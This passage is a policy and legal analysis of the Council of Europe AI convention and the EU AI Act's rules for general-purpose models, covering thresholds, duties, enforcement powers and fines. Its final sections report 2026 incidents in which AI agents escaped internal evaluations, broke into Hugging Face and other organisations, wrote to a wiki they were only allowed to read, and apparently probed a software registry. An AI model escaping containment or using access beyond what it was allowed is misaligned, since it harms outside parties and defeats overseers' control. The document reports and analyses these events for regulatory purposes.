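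| Condition | Required | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratifications in total | 5 | 2 |
| Ratifications by Council of Europe member states | 3 | 1 |

The convention therefore needs at least three more ratifications, two of them by member states. It would then take effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. Even if three suitable signatories had ratified in the first week of December, the convention would not have taken effect until 1 April 2027.

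Some web pages give a different account. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) reports that the convention had passed the threshold and would take effect on 1 November 2025. It lists the United Kingdom, France, Norway and Moldova among the countries that had ratified, but none of them had. No EU country, including France, had even signed in its own name, because EU countries take part through the EU.

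The United States and the United Kingdom signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. By December 2026, neither had ratified it or made a declaration about private companies. The United States has therefore accepted no obligation to apply the convention to its frontier developers. China has not signed it.

### The San Francisco laboratory

The hypothetical San Francisco laboratory had no duties under the convention in December 2026. Its position would change little if the convention took effect without the United States. The AI Act would still cover its sales in Paris, and Singapore is not a signatory. No party to the convention would have to regulate the three months of in-house use in California.

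The convention would affect the laboratory more directly if a government bought access to its model. If a ministry in Bosnia and Herzegovina used the model to help decide benefit claims, Article 3(1)(a) would require the state to apply the convention in full, because the ministry is a public authority. The ministry would need documentation about the system and a way for claimants to challenge its decisions, and it would probably have to get some of that information from the laboratory. It could write these requirements into the contract. The laboratory could refuse and lose the sale, but if it agreed, a court could enforce the terms. The contract would affect what the laboratory disclosed about this one use of the model, but it would give the ministry no say over whether the laboratory trained a stronger one.

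American ratification would not necessarily do more. Congress could pass a law applying the convention's principles to AI companies, which the laboratory would have to obey. But the United States could choose "other appropriate measures" and cite voluntary commitments. The laboratory's own safety framework might then count towards the country's compliance, even though the laboratory could still rewrite it.

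The convention also allows a federal state to make a reservation about the division of power between its central government and its regions. If the United States made that reservation, the federal government would have to tell California about provisions within California's responsibility and encourage it to act on them, but would not have to force it to.

### A base for later rules?

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of members of national parliaments, welcomed the draft but regretted that it "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* calls this difference a potentially significant loophole. The criticism is largely right for frontier developers, because the convention has so far added nothing to their duties in the EU, and elsewhere it lets governments rely on promises that companies have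 already made.

The Council of Europe deliberately chose a framework convention, which sets out broad principles and leaves the details to governments. According to Stoyanova, a feasibility study published by a Council of Europe committee in 2020 argued that detailed obligations might be premature, that rigid ones might obstruct innovation, and that states would be more willing to join a general agreement. The convention's preamble allows for later instruments on specific issues, and the explanatory report suggests using protocols to amend the convention if major changes are needed. This approach worked for the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set few specific obligations, but two years later governments followed it with the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals causing the damage.

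Stoyanova also argues that the convention's general wording does not necessarily make its duties weak. The convention aims to make AI activities fully consistent with human rights, and she argues that it obliges states to regulate private actors, including by preventing harm. This is a serious argument in Europe, where people can take their governments to a human rights court, but it is less useful for constraining developers in the United States.

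A later protocol also depends on states joining the convention first. The negotiators gave up direct rules for companies, and in the 27 months after the convention opened for signature, it attracted 21 signatures but only two ratifications. The Conference of the Parties, which could propose additions, cannot begin work until the convention takes effect. Even then, every party must accept an ordinary amendment, so one government could block it. A protocol on frontier developers would need the support of governments that had each kept the right to decide how to treat companies. The proposed UN framework convention on AI could face the same difficulty with more members.

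## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The EU has promised to carry out the convention through the AI Act, which has a chapter on general-purpose models. Unlike the convention, that chapter binds companies directly, and its duties have applied to providers since 2 August 2025. For the first year, the AI Office could ask providers questions but could not force them to answer. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models, impose fines and require companies to take models off the market.

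### Who has to comply

The Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. A company can do this by selling access to the model, or by building the model into its own product, such as a chatbot, and offering that in the EU. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, writes that the Act could also cover a company that sells its model only outside the EU, if a customer builds the model into a system that reaches the EU market.

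The European Commission's guidelines give a rough test for whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists two signs, training compute above 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language or turn text into images or video. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a smaller version made from a larger model still counts if the larger one met the test.

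The heavier duties apply only to models with systemic risk. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's online text of the Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider can contest this by showing that its model's capabilities do not present such a risk. The Commission can also classify a model trained with less compute as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and it can change the threshold as technology improves.

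The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a tenth of the 10^26 that some other laws use. Anthropic's 2026 models that were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP could therefore fall outside those laws but still be subject to the EU's systemic-risk rules. If training keeps getting more efficient, leading models could eventually fall below 10^25 FLOP. To keep covering them, the Commission would have to lower the threshold or designate models one at a time.

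A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. This duty can arise during a training run, months before release. The provider does not need the Commission's permission to continue.

IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, confirms that research and development before release is otherwise largely outside the Act. But the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider also places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Purely internal uses are exempt if they are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights, but this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A frontier developer may therefore have duties for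 a model that only its staff use in their ordinary work, though how far this applies to models it never releases is disputed.

### What providers must do

*Article 53* gives all providers four duties. They must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and provide it to the AI Office on request. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect copyright owners' opt-outs from data mining. They must also publish a summary of the content they used for training, following the AI Office's template.

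Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two of these duties if they publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the market. Article 54, in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Act, requires the representative to check that the documentation exists and the provider has met its duties, and to keep a copy of the documentation for ten years. The AI Office can deal with the representative instead of the provider. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why.

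The representative gives the AI Office someone in Europe to hold accountable for paperwork, and may also warn the office of problems. But the provider chooses the representative and supplies most of the representative's information. A firm in Dublin that holds the documents for a laboratory in San Francisco may be unable to tell whether they are complete.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that stem from the model's development. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

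| Duty | Decision it affects | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model | What to disclose | Whether to train the model |
| Documentation and information for customers | What to disclose | How much of this the public sees |
| Copyright policy | What to train | Which lawful data to use, and how large a model to build |
| Public summary of training content | What to disclose | Whether to publish more detail |
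| Testing and reducing systemic risks | What to release, and partly what to train | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable, unless the Commission steps in |
| Reporting serious incidents | What to disclose | Whether to tell the public |
| Cybersecurity | How to store and use the model | Which protections to buy or build |

The Act does not require a licence to train or release a general-purpose model. Its most direct limit on training is the copyright duty, which concerns the data and not how capable the model becomes. Article 55 could have a larger effect, because a company that takes its risk assessment seriously may have to change or delay a model. But the article sets no level of risk above which a company must stop. The company first decides whether the risk is acceptable, as it does under its own safety framework, and the AI Office can challenge that decision later.

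Providers give regulators much of the newly required information in confidence. The Act protects trade secrets in the documents they submit, so the AI Office may know a good deal about a model that outside researchers do not.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is short and gives little detail about what counts as an adequate test or safeguard. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides more. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

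Under the safety chapter, a company writes and follows a safety framework, and gives the AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. Every signatory must consider the risks of loss of control over a model, offensive hacking, large-scale manipulation and AI that helps people make biological and similar weapons. Signatories still choose many of their own thresholds. Unlike purely voluntary frameworks, these frameworks go to a public authority, which can ask why a company departed from its own.

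Signing the Code of Practice does not change a company's duties under the Act or guarantee that it has met them. In its reasons for the 2026 amendments, the EU legislature stated that codes of practice have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a company has complied (EUR-Lex). A company that does not rely on the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance and let the Commission assess them.

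The practical advantage of signing the Code is lighter scrutiny. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, reports that the Commission, in its guidelines, promises signatories more trust and warns other companies to expect more requests for more detailed information. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

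Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the Code. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Neither company is exempt from the Act. If Meta places a systemic-risk model on the EU market, it has to test the model and report serious incidents like any other provider, but it has to work out for itself how to show that it complies.

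### From a conversation to a recall

In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says the AI Office's first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and that it may use formal powers where these are not sufficient. The office held such dialogues throughout the first year and expected to intensify them after August 2026.

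A formal case can also start with a complaint or an alert. Companies that build on a model can complain about its provider through a channel that the Commission described in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The scientific panel can send an alert about a systemic risk if at least a simple majority supports it, according to rules on EUR-Lex.

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer. Of the Commission's enforcement powers, this one takes the least effort to use because the company does most of the work. It is also the easiest for a company to frustrate, since the company writes the answers and the AI Office may not know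 what is missing.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model if the developer's answers are not enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that, when evaluating a general-purpose model, the European Commission can ask the company for the model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also require the company to turn off logging of what its evaluators do. That makes it harder for a developer to learn which tests a regulator uses and prepare its models to pass them.

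The company cannot veto the experts or their findings, unlike Anthropic when METR reviewed its risk report. It can send the Commission reasons to doubt an expert's independence, but the Commission decides. The Commission must also consider whether an expert has had contracts with any provider, looking back at least twelve months. People who know frontier models well often learned about them by working with the companies, and Christoph says there are few qualified evaluators.

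In April 2026, CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, called for "significant improvements" to the draft of these rules in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the final regulation took effect on 10 August, eight days after the powers themselves.

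Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54. It can also ask the provider to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although these are formally requests, a provider that ignores one can face a fine.

The first of these powers does not cover Article 55, so the Commission cannot use it to tell a company with poor safety testing to test properly. The Commission could instead fine the company for breaching Article 55, or evaluate the model and then demand safeguards. It could also restrict the model, for which the article granting these powers requires only that the step be "necessary and appropriate". A dispute over weak testing may therefore take longer to resolve than one over missing paperwork, even though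 testing matters more.

The company may prefer to settle. If it offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often change their conduct to end an investigation without a finding against them. A settlement could change a model within weeks, whereas a court challenge to a fine could take years.

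The July regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do this where there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and the evidence at first sight shows a breach. This is the closest the EU comes to blocking a release, but it depends on the Commission learning of the danger in time. The power is in the Commission's implementing regulation but not in Articles 91 to 93, so a company might argue in the EU's courts that the Commission had no authority to create it.

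### What a fine could cost

*Article 101* caps a fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the calculation is:

3% × €20 billion = €600 million

That is well above €15 million, so the maximum is €600 million, or about eleven days' turnover. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

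The same cap applies whether the company has broken one of its duties, withheld information, ignored a corrective measure or refused access to its model. Christoph gives a lower cap of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, which would make the maximum here €200 million. Article 101 contains no such lower cap. A lower cap would give a company with something to hide a reason to pay the smaller fine and withhold the evidence.

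The Commission can fine a company only if it shows that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The fine may be lower than the maximum, because it must be proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The company gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission generally has five years to act, and each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

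Christoph notes that the EU's maximum fines are higher for breaches of data protection law, at 4% of turnover, and of the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, at 6%. The AI Act's fines could still be large enough to matter. The hypothetical San Francisco laboratory, with $2 billion in revenue, could face a fine of $60 million, a fifth of the $300 million it earns in the EU each year. But if it had only a one-in-five chance of getting caught, the expected cost would be $12 million, or about two days' revenue. The AI Office could deter such a company more by getting better at finding breaches than by winning a modest increase in the cap.

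### Thirty-six people

In July 2026 the AI Office's unit for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 staff, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups had warned the Commission in a letter that the office's resources did not match its tasks. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The gap is large, though the two numbers are not directly comparable because supervision includes work besides evaluation.

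A small unit can send out many information requests, but it will find it harder to examine several leading models in depth when each company may release a new one every few months. Outside experts can help, if enough of them are independent. The 2026 amendments require adequate resources for the AI Office, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the money still depends on the EU's ordinary budget negotiations.

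The office also depends on companies for information, because providers test their own models, judge the results and report their own serious incidents. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company in July 2026, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, Brando Benifei, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The Next Web also reported that the AI Office and its evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The office has since gained the power to compel access to models that fall under the Act.

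Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm WSGR. The extra time makes little difference at the frontier, where a model from early 2025 is already several generations behind. It matters more for old models that businesses still run because they are cheap or because the businesses' software depends on them.

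### What the 2026 amendments changed

The amendments of July 2026 mainly delayed a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk AI systems. These cover AI in sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. The rules for sensitive uses apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for products apply from 2 August 2028. The EU legislature explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance unnecessarily expensive.

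The amendments did not change the thresholds, duties, powers or fines for general-purpose models. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a law firm's summary, confirms that they did not suspend or defer duties that already applied to these models. A company that uses a model to sort job applications therefore has sixteen more months to comply, while the company that built the model has no extra time.

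The amendments strengthened the AI Office in one respect. With some exceptions, it is now the sole supervisor of AI systems built by the same company or corporate group as the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot. For these systems, the office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate. Articles 91 to 93 give it no comparable right to enter premises when it investigates a model itself.

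Geography also limits the right of entry. Inspectors visiting a Californian developer's European office might find lawyers and sales staff, while the researchers and computers remained out of reach in the United States. The extra systems also add to the workload of an office that was already understaffed.

### Do EU rules spread?

Companies sometimes follow EU rules everywhere because making one version of a product for the whole world is cheaper than making two. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. It depends on companies wanting to keep selling in the EU and finding it hard to make a separate version for that market.

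A developer trains a model once, at great cost, and is unlikely to train a second one for Europe, so EU rules on training also affect the model it sells elsewhere. If it leaves out copyrighted material to satisfy the EU, the model it sells in Singapore lacks that material too. If it tests the model for dangerous abilities and protects the weights better, customers everywhere benefit. Readers outside Europe can also see the public summary of training content. However, a company can easily limit release by region, blocking European accounts while opening the service to everyone else.

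There is some evidence that the EU's rules affect safety practices worldwide. For example, OpenAI uses a single framework for both the EU's Code and California's law. But leading companies had safety frameworks before the Code existed, so the EU may have done more to stop them from dropping such practices than to make them adopt them in the first place.

On release, several companies have treated Europe separately:

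- Google opened its chatbot Bard to more than 180 countries and territories in May 2023, but not to the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator asked for more information.
- Meta announced in July 2024 that it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU. The licence for Llama 3.2 that September gave no rights to those models to individuals or companies based there.
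- OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 without the EU, and added it at the end of February 2025, nearly three months later.

These cases show that companies do leave Europe out, which weakens any claim that EU rules automatically become world rules. They are poor evidence about the AI Act itself, because all three happened before its duties for general-purpose models applied, and the disputes over Bard and Meta's models were largely about data protection. Fear of the coming Act may have contributed, but the dates alone can't show whether it did.

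The EU's approach could also spread if other governments borrow it. Christoph points to an international network that includes the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea and is developing shared methods for evaluating AI. If the AI Office's evaluations prove useful, other regulators may adopt its methods without copying the law.

### The cost to Europe

Critics argue that the Act leaves Europeans with older tools and less investment. A delay of two or three months puts a software company in Berlin at a disadvantage if its competitors in Boston already have the new model. Investors may also prefer to fund developers in places with fewer rules. In July 2025 the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to pause key parts of the Act for two years. Their request is harder to dismiss than a complaint from American companies,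 because the signatories stood to benefit from a strong European industry.

Supporters reply that the most demanding rules fall on very few companies, most of them foreign. The Next Web observes that the Act will overwhelmingly regulate non-European companies, since Europe has no industry-leading developer. A start-up that builds an application on someone else's model generally does not take on the model provider's duties. It gains a right to information about the model and can complain to the Commission if the provider does not supply it. American companies were also ahead before the rules applied. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who supports enforcement, says Europe lacks "the capital to finance our own alternatives".

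The reply is more convincing about investment than about access to models. Europe was short of large technology companies and venture capital long before the AI Act, and safety testing costs little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop a leading model. It would be hard to show that Article 55 prevented a European rival to OpenAI from emerging. But companies have already withheld models from Europe over other EU laws, and they could do so again over the AI Act, particularly now that the US government opposes EU enforcement against American companies.

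A developer also loses revenue when it withholds a model. If the San Francisco laboratory stopped selling in the EU to avoid the Act, it would give up $300 million a year to escape a maximum fine of $60 million. It would be more likely to delay one new model and keep selling its old ones, which would cost it much less but make its customers in Paris wait for the new model.

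## The first test of the EU AI Act: agents that broke out of company tests

The AI Office's first test case arose before the office had the power to act on such cases. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, which use a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped from an internal evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model under test also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

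The incidents involved loss of control and cyber offence, two of the systemic risks listed in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. But the Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and both companies were testing when their agents got out. The Commission has since questioned both companies, while lawyers dispute whether the Act applies.

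### What the companies reported

Brando Benifei learned of the Hugging Face attack from a corporate blog, but the Commission already knew. On 31 July a Commission official told reporters that both providers had informed it of their incidents before the public knew, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. The Commission had said little in public until then. Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, describing Europe's response as "silence".

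OpenAI also reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office under the Act's rules on serious incidents. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones.

Two older incidents came to light in September. In May, thousands of OpenAI agents had posted about 18,000 messages on a German-language wiki that they were only allowed to read. Independent security researchers also said that OpenAI's agents had that month targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempt.

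Published accounts differ on what OpenAI told the AI Office about the wiki. Asked about the wiki on 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) reported eleven days later that OpenAI had filed a report on Hugging Face but none on the wiki or RubyGems. Regnier may have meant the Hugging Face report, which would reconcile the two accounts. He declined to say when the report he mentioned had arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI sent it promptly.

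The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as serious harm to health or property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that looks for a way into a system and fails may cause none of these. Euractiv found the law unclear on how serious an incident must be and suggested that OpenAI was reading the reporting duty narrowly. A narrow reading spares the AI Office many trivial reports, but it also lets the company decide which early warnings the office sees.

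### Questions and a threat of recall

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. The requests, titled "Simple request for information", went to more than 30 providers. Mätzler (2026) writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55. One set of questions covered safety and security, and another covered copyright and transparency.

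It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic received the August requests. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission was already talking to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

On 11 September, the day the researchers published their account of RubyGems, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could evaluate models, demand that companies reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ENISA is separate from the AI Office, and its tests were not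 a formal evaluation by that office.

On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told the scientific panel that advises the AI Office that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. In Dublin five days later, she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

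Virkkunen did not name the companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic the same day. Both had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged those documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. Formal requests carry the threat of a fine, so they gave the office more leverage, though it was still only asking questions.

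In November the Commission followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

Both companies have replied, but neither they nor the Commission have published the replies. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had announced no formal evaluation of either company's models, no corrective measure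 and no fine.

In its first four months of enforcement, the AI Office changed what the two companies had to disclose to it but did not publicly restrict what they trained, used or released. Some campaigners wanted it to move faster. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. In an open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

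The office has reason to be cautious, because a court could respond to a weak case by narrowing its powers over every developer. Both break-ins also happened before the Commission gained the power to fine, so a company could argue that it cannot be fined for them, although the duties had applied for almost a year. That argument would not excuse misleading answers given after the power began. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request, misleading the Commission or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own".

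### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Righini also said that a US address does not put a laboratory outside the regulator's reach. The dispute is over when the Act starts to apply. Article 2(1) applies it to providers that place general-purpose models or AI systems on the EU market, or put AI systems into service in the EU. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before it is placed on the market or put into service.

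Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He told Euronews that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping during tests, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say a company had put an agent into service because the agent escaped.

An anonymous Commission official partly agreed, saying, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which operates worldwide. The OpenAI incident also affected customers in the EU. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

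On the wording alone, Scannell has the better argument. Article 2(8) excludes testing from the Act, with no exception for tests that cause damage elsewhere. Testing "in real world conditions" is still covered, and the Commission might argue that a test meets that description once the agents reach somebody else's servers. However, the Act defines such testing as something a company does outside the laboratory to gather data, and that definition fits an accident poorly.

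The Commission has a less direct argument that may work better. Article 55's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks covers those that stem from a model's development. The Code of Practice, which both companies signed, extends this duty to the model's whole lifecycle, including before release. Under the Code, a company should continue developing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable.

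Once a company sells a model in the EU, the AI Office can ask how the company assessed it before the sale. A break-out during testing would be evidence of a poor assessment. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would not have to show that the Act covered the test itself, but this approach works only if the company eventually puts the model on the EU market.

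### Four routes to covering internal use

Besides testing a model before release, a company may have employees use it for months in their ordinary work. Whether the Act covers this internal use is an open question, according to Pistillo (2025) in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI. The memorandum identifies four ways Article 2(1) might cover it.

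One argument for applying the Act is that the company has put a system into service. The Act's definition of that term includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union", and a Californian developer arguably does that when it gives an internal coding agent to engineers in its Dublin office. But the meaning of "in the Union" is unsettled, and the phrase is hard to apply to a system that only staff in California use.

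Another is that the company has placed a system on the market. It does this when it first supplies the system for use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. Other EU product rules treat use in a trader's own business as commercial, so an internal tool might qualify. The Commission's guidelines lend this some support, because they list using a general-purpose model for internal processes as an example of placing it on the market.

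But few people would say a company had put a tool on the market by giving it to its own staff. This interpretation also leaves little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service, although the legislature used both terms. Pistillo acknowledges both problems. The guidelines show how the Commission intends to apply the Act, but they do not bind the EU's courts.

A third route is Article 2(1)(b), which covers "deployers" located in the EU, meaning anyone there who uses an AI system under their own authority. That definition does not exclude a developer's own European staff. But this route does not cover staff elsewhere, and it imposes the duties of deployers of systems rather than those in Article 55, which apply to providers of models.

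The last route, Article 2(1)(c), covers providers and deployers outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU. For example, a laboratory might run a research agent in California and send the results to colleagues in Paris. This route has the longest reach because the system can stay in the United States. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, refers to output "intended to be used in the Union". This wording fits a shared research result much better than an attack nobody intended.

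All four routes cover AI systems, but the systemic-risk duties apply to general-purpose models. Article 2(1)(a) mentions those models only in connection with a company placing them on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

Pistillo uses Recital 97 to connect the two. It treats a model as placed on the market once the company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An internal coding agent is a model connected to tools it may use. Much of what frontier developers do internally would therefore qualify, at least where the model has systemic risk.

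A recital can help explain an article but cannot override it. The memorandum itself relies on this rule to reject a broad version of the research exemption found in a different recital. A developer could use the same rule against Recital 97 and argue that the legislature deliberately left models put into service out of Article 2. Pistillo answers that the Act would then perversely cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones. This is a good argument about the law's purpose, though a court might say that the legislature has to fix the gap.

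### The exemption for science

A developer whose agents do AI research might also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems that a company has specifically developed, and uses, for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo considers this exemption narrow. A model that also writes code for commercial products has more than one purpose. Recital 25 also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which the Act covers once a company puts the system into service.

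The Act defines neither scientific research nor product-oriented research, so the memorandum borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law. Under that law, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes developing a product or scaling up its production, even in a full-size factory. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the failure, but not an agent that helps build the company's next commercial model.

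EU data protection law is another possible guide, besides the chemicals law. It takes a broad view of scientific research that includes technological development and privately funded work. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the memorandum, accepts that the Commission could also decide to include research on the scale of the particle collider at CERN. Even so, a frontier developer would struggle to show that science was the only purpose of a general-purpose model it hoped to sell.

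Pistillo's approach may not help the Commission with the events of summer 2026. According to Apollo Research, Article 2(8) exempts training and experiments from the Act until the company deploys the model, internally or externally. If nobody yet used OpenAI's model for ordinary work, the Act would not cover the evaluation even on this view. If staff already relied on the model, the Act might have applied before the test began.

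### An attack on a server in Lyon

The hypothetical San Francisco laboratory sells an older model in Paris, and its staff have used a stronger one internally for three months. Suppose agents running on the stronger model break into a server in Lyon and destroy a company's records. Whether the Act applies to the stronger model depends on what the agents were doing and how a court interprets the law.

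| What the agents were doing | Only release counts | Internal deployment also counts (Pistillo) | Effects on the EU market count (the Commission official) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part in a test of a model that nobody yet uses for work | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Ordinary work, with all staff in San Francisco | Not covered | Doubtful | Probably covered |
| Ordinary work, with some users in a Dublin office | Not covered | Covered, unless the model's sole purpose is scientific research | Probably covered |

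If all the staff are in San Francisco, the laboratory is not using the system in the EU, supplying it to the EU market or employing anyone who uses it there. The Act could then apply only if the system's output is used in the EU, and it is a stretch to say that somebody "used" the agents' output in Lyon when the agents destroyed records there. That changes if the laboratory opens a Dublin office and one engineer there logs in to the stronger model. The login does not make an attack on Lyon more likely, but it could decide whether the laboratory owed the EU a risk assessment.

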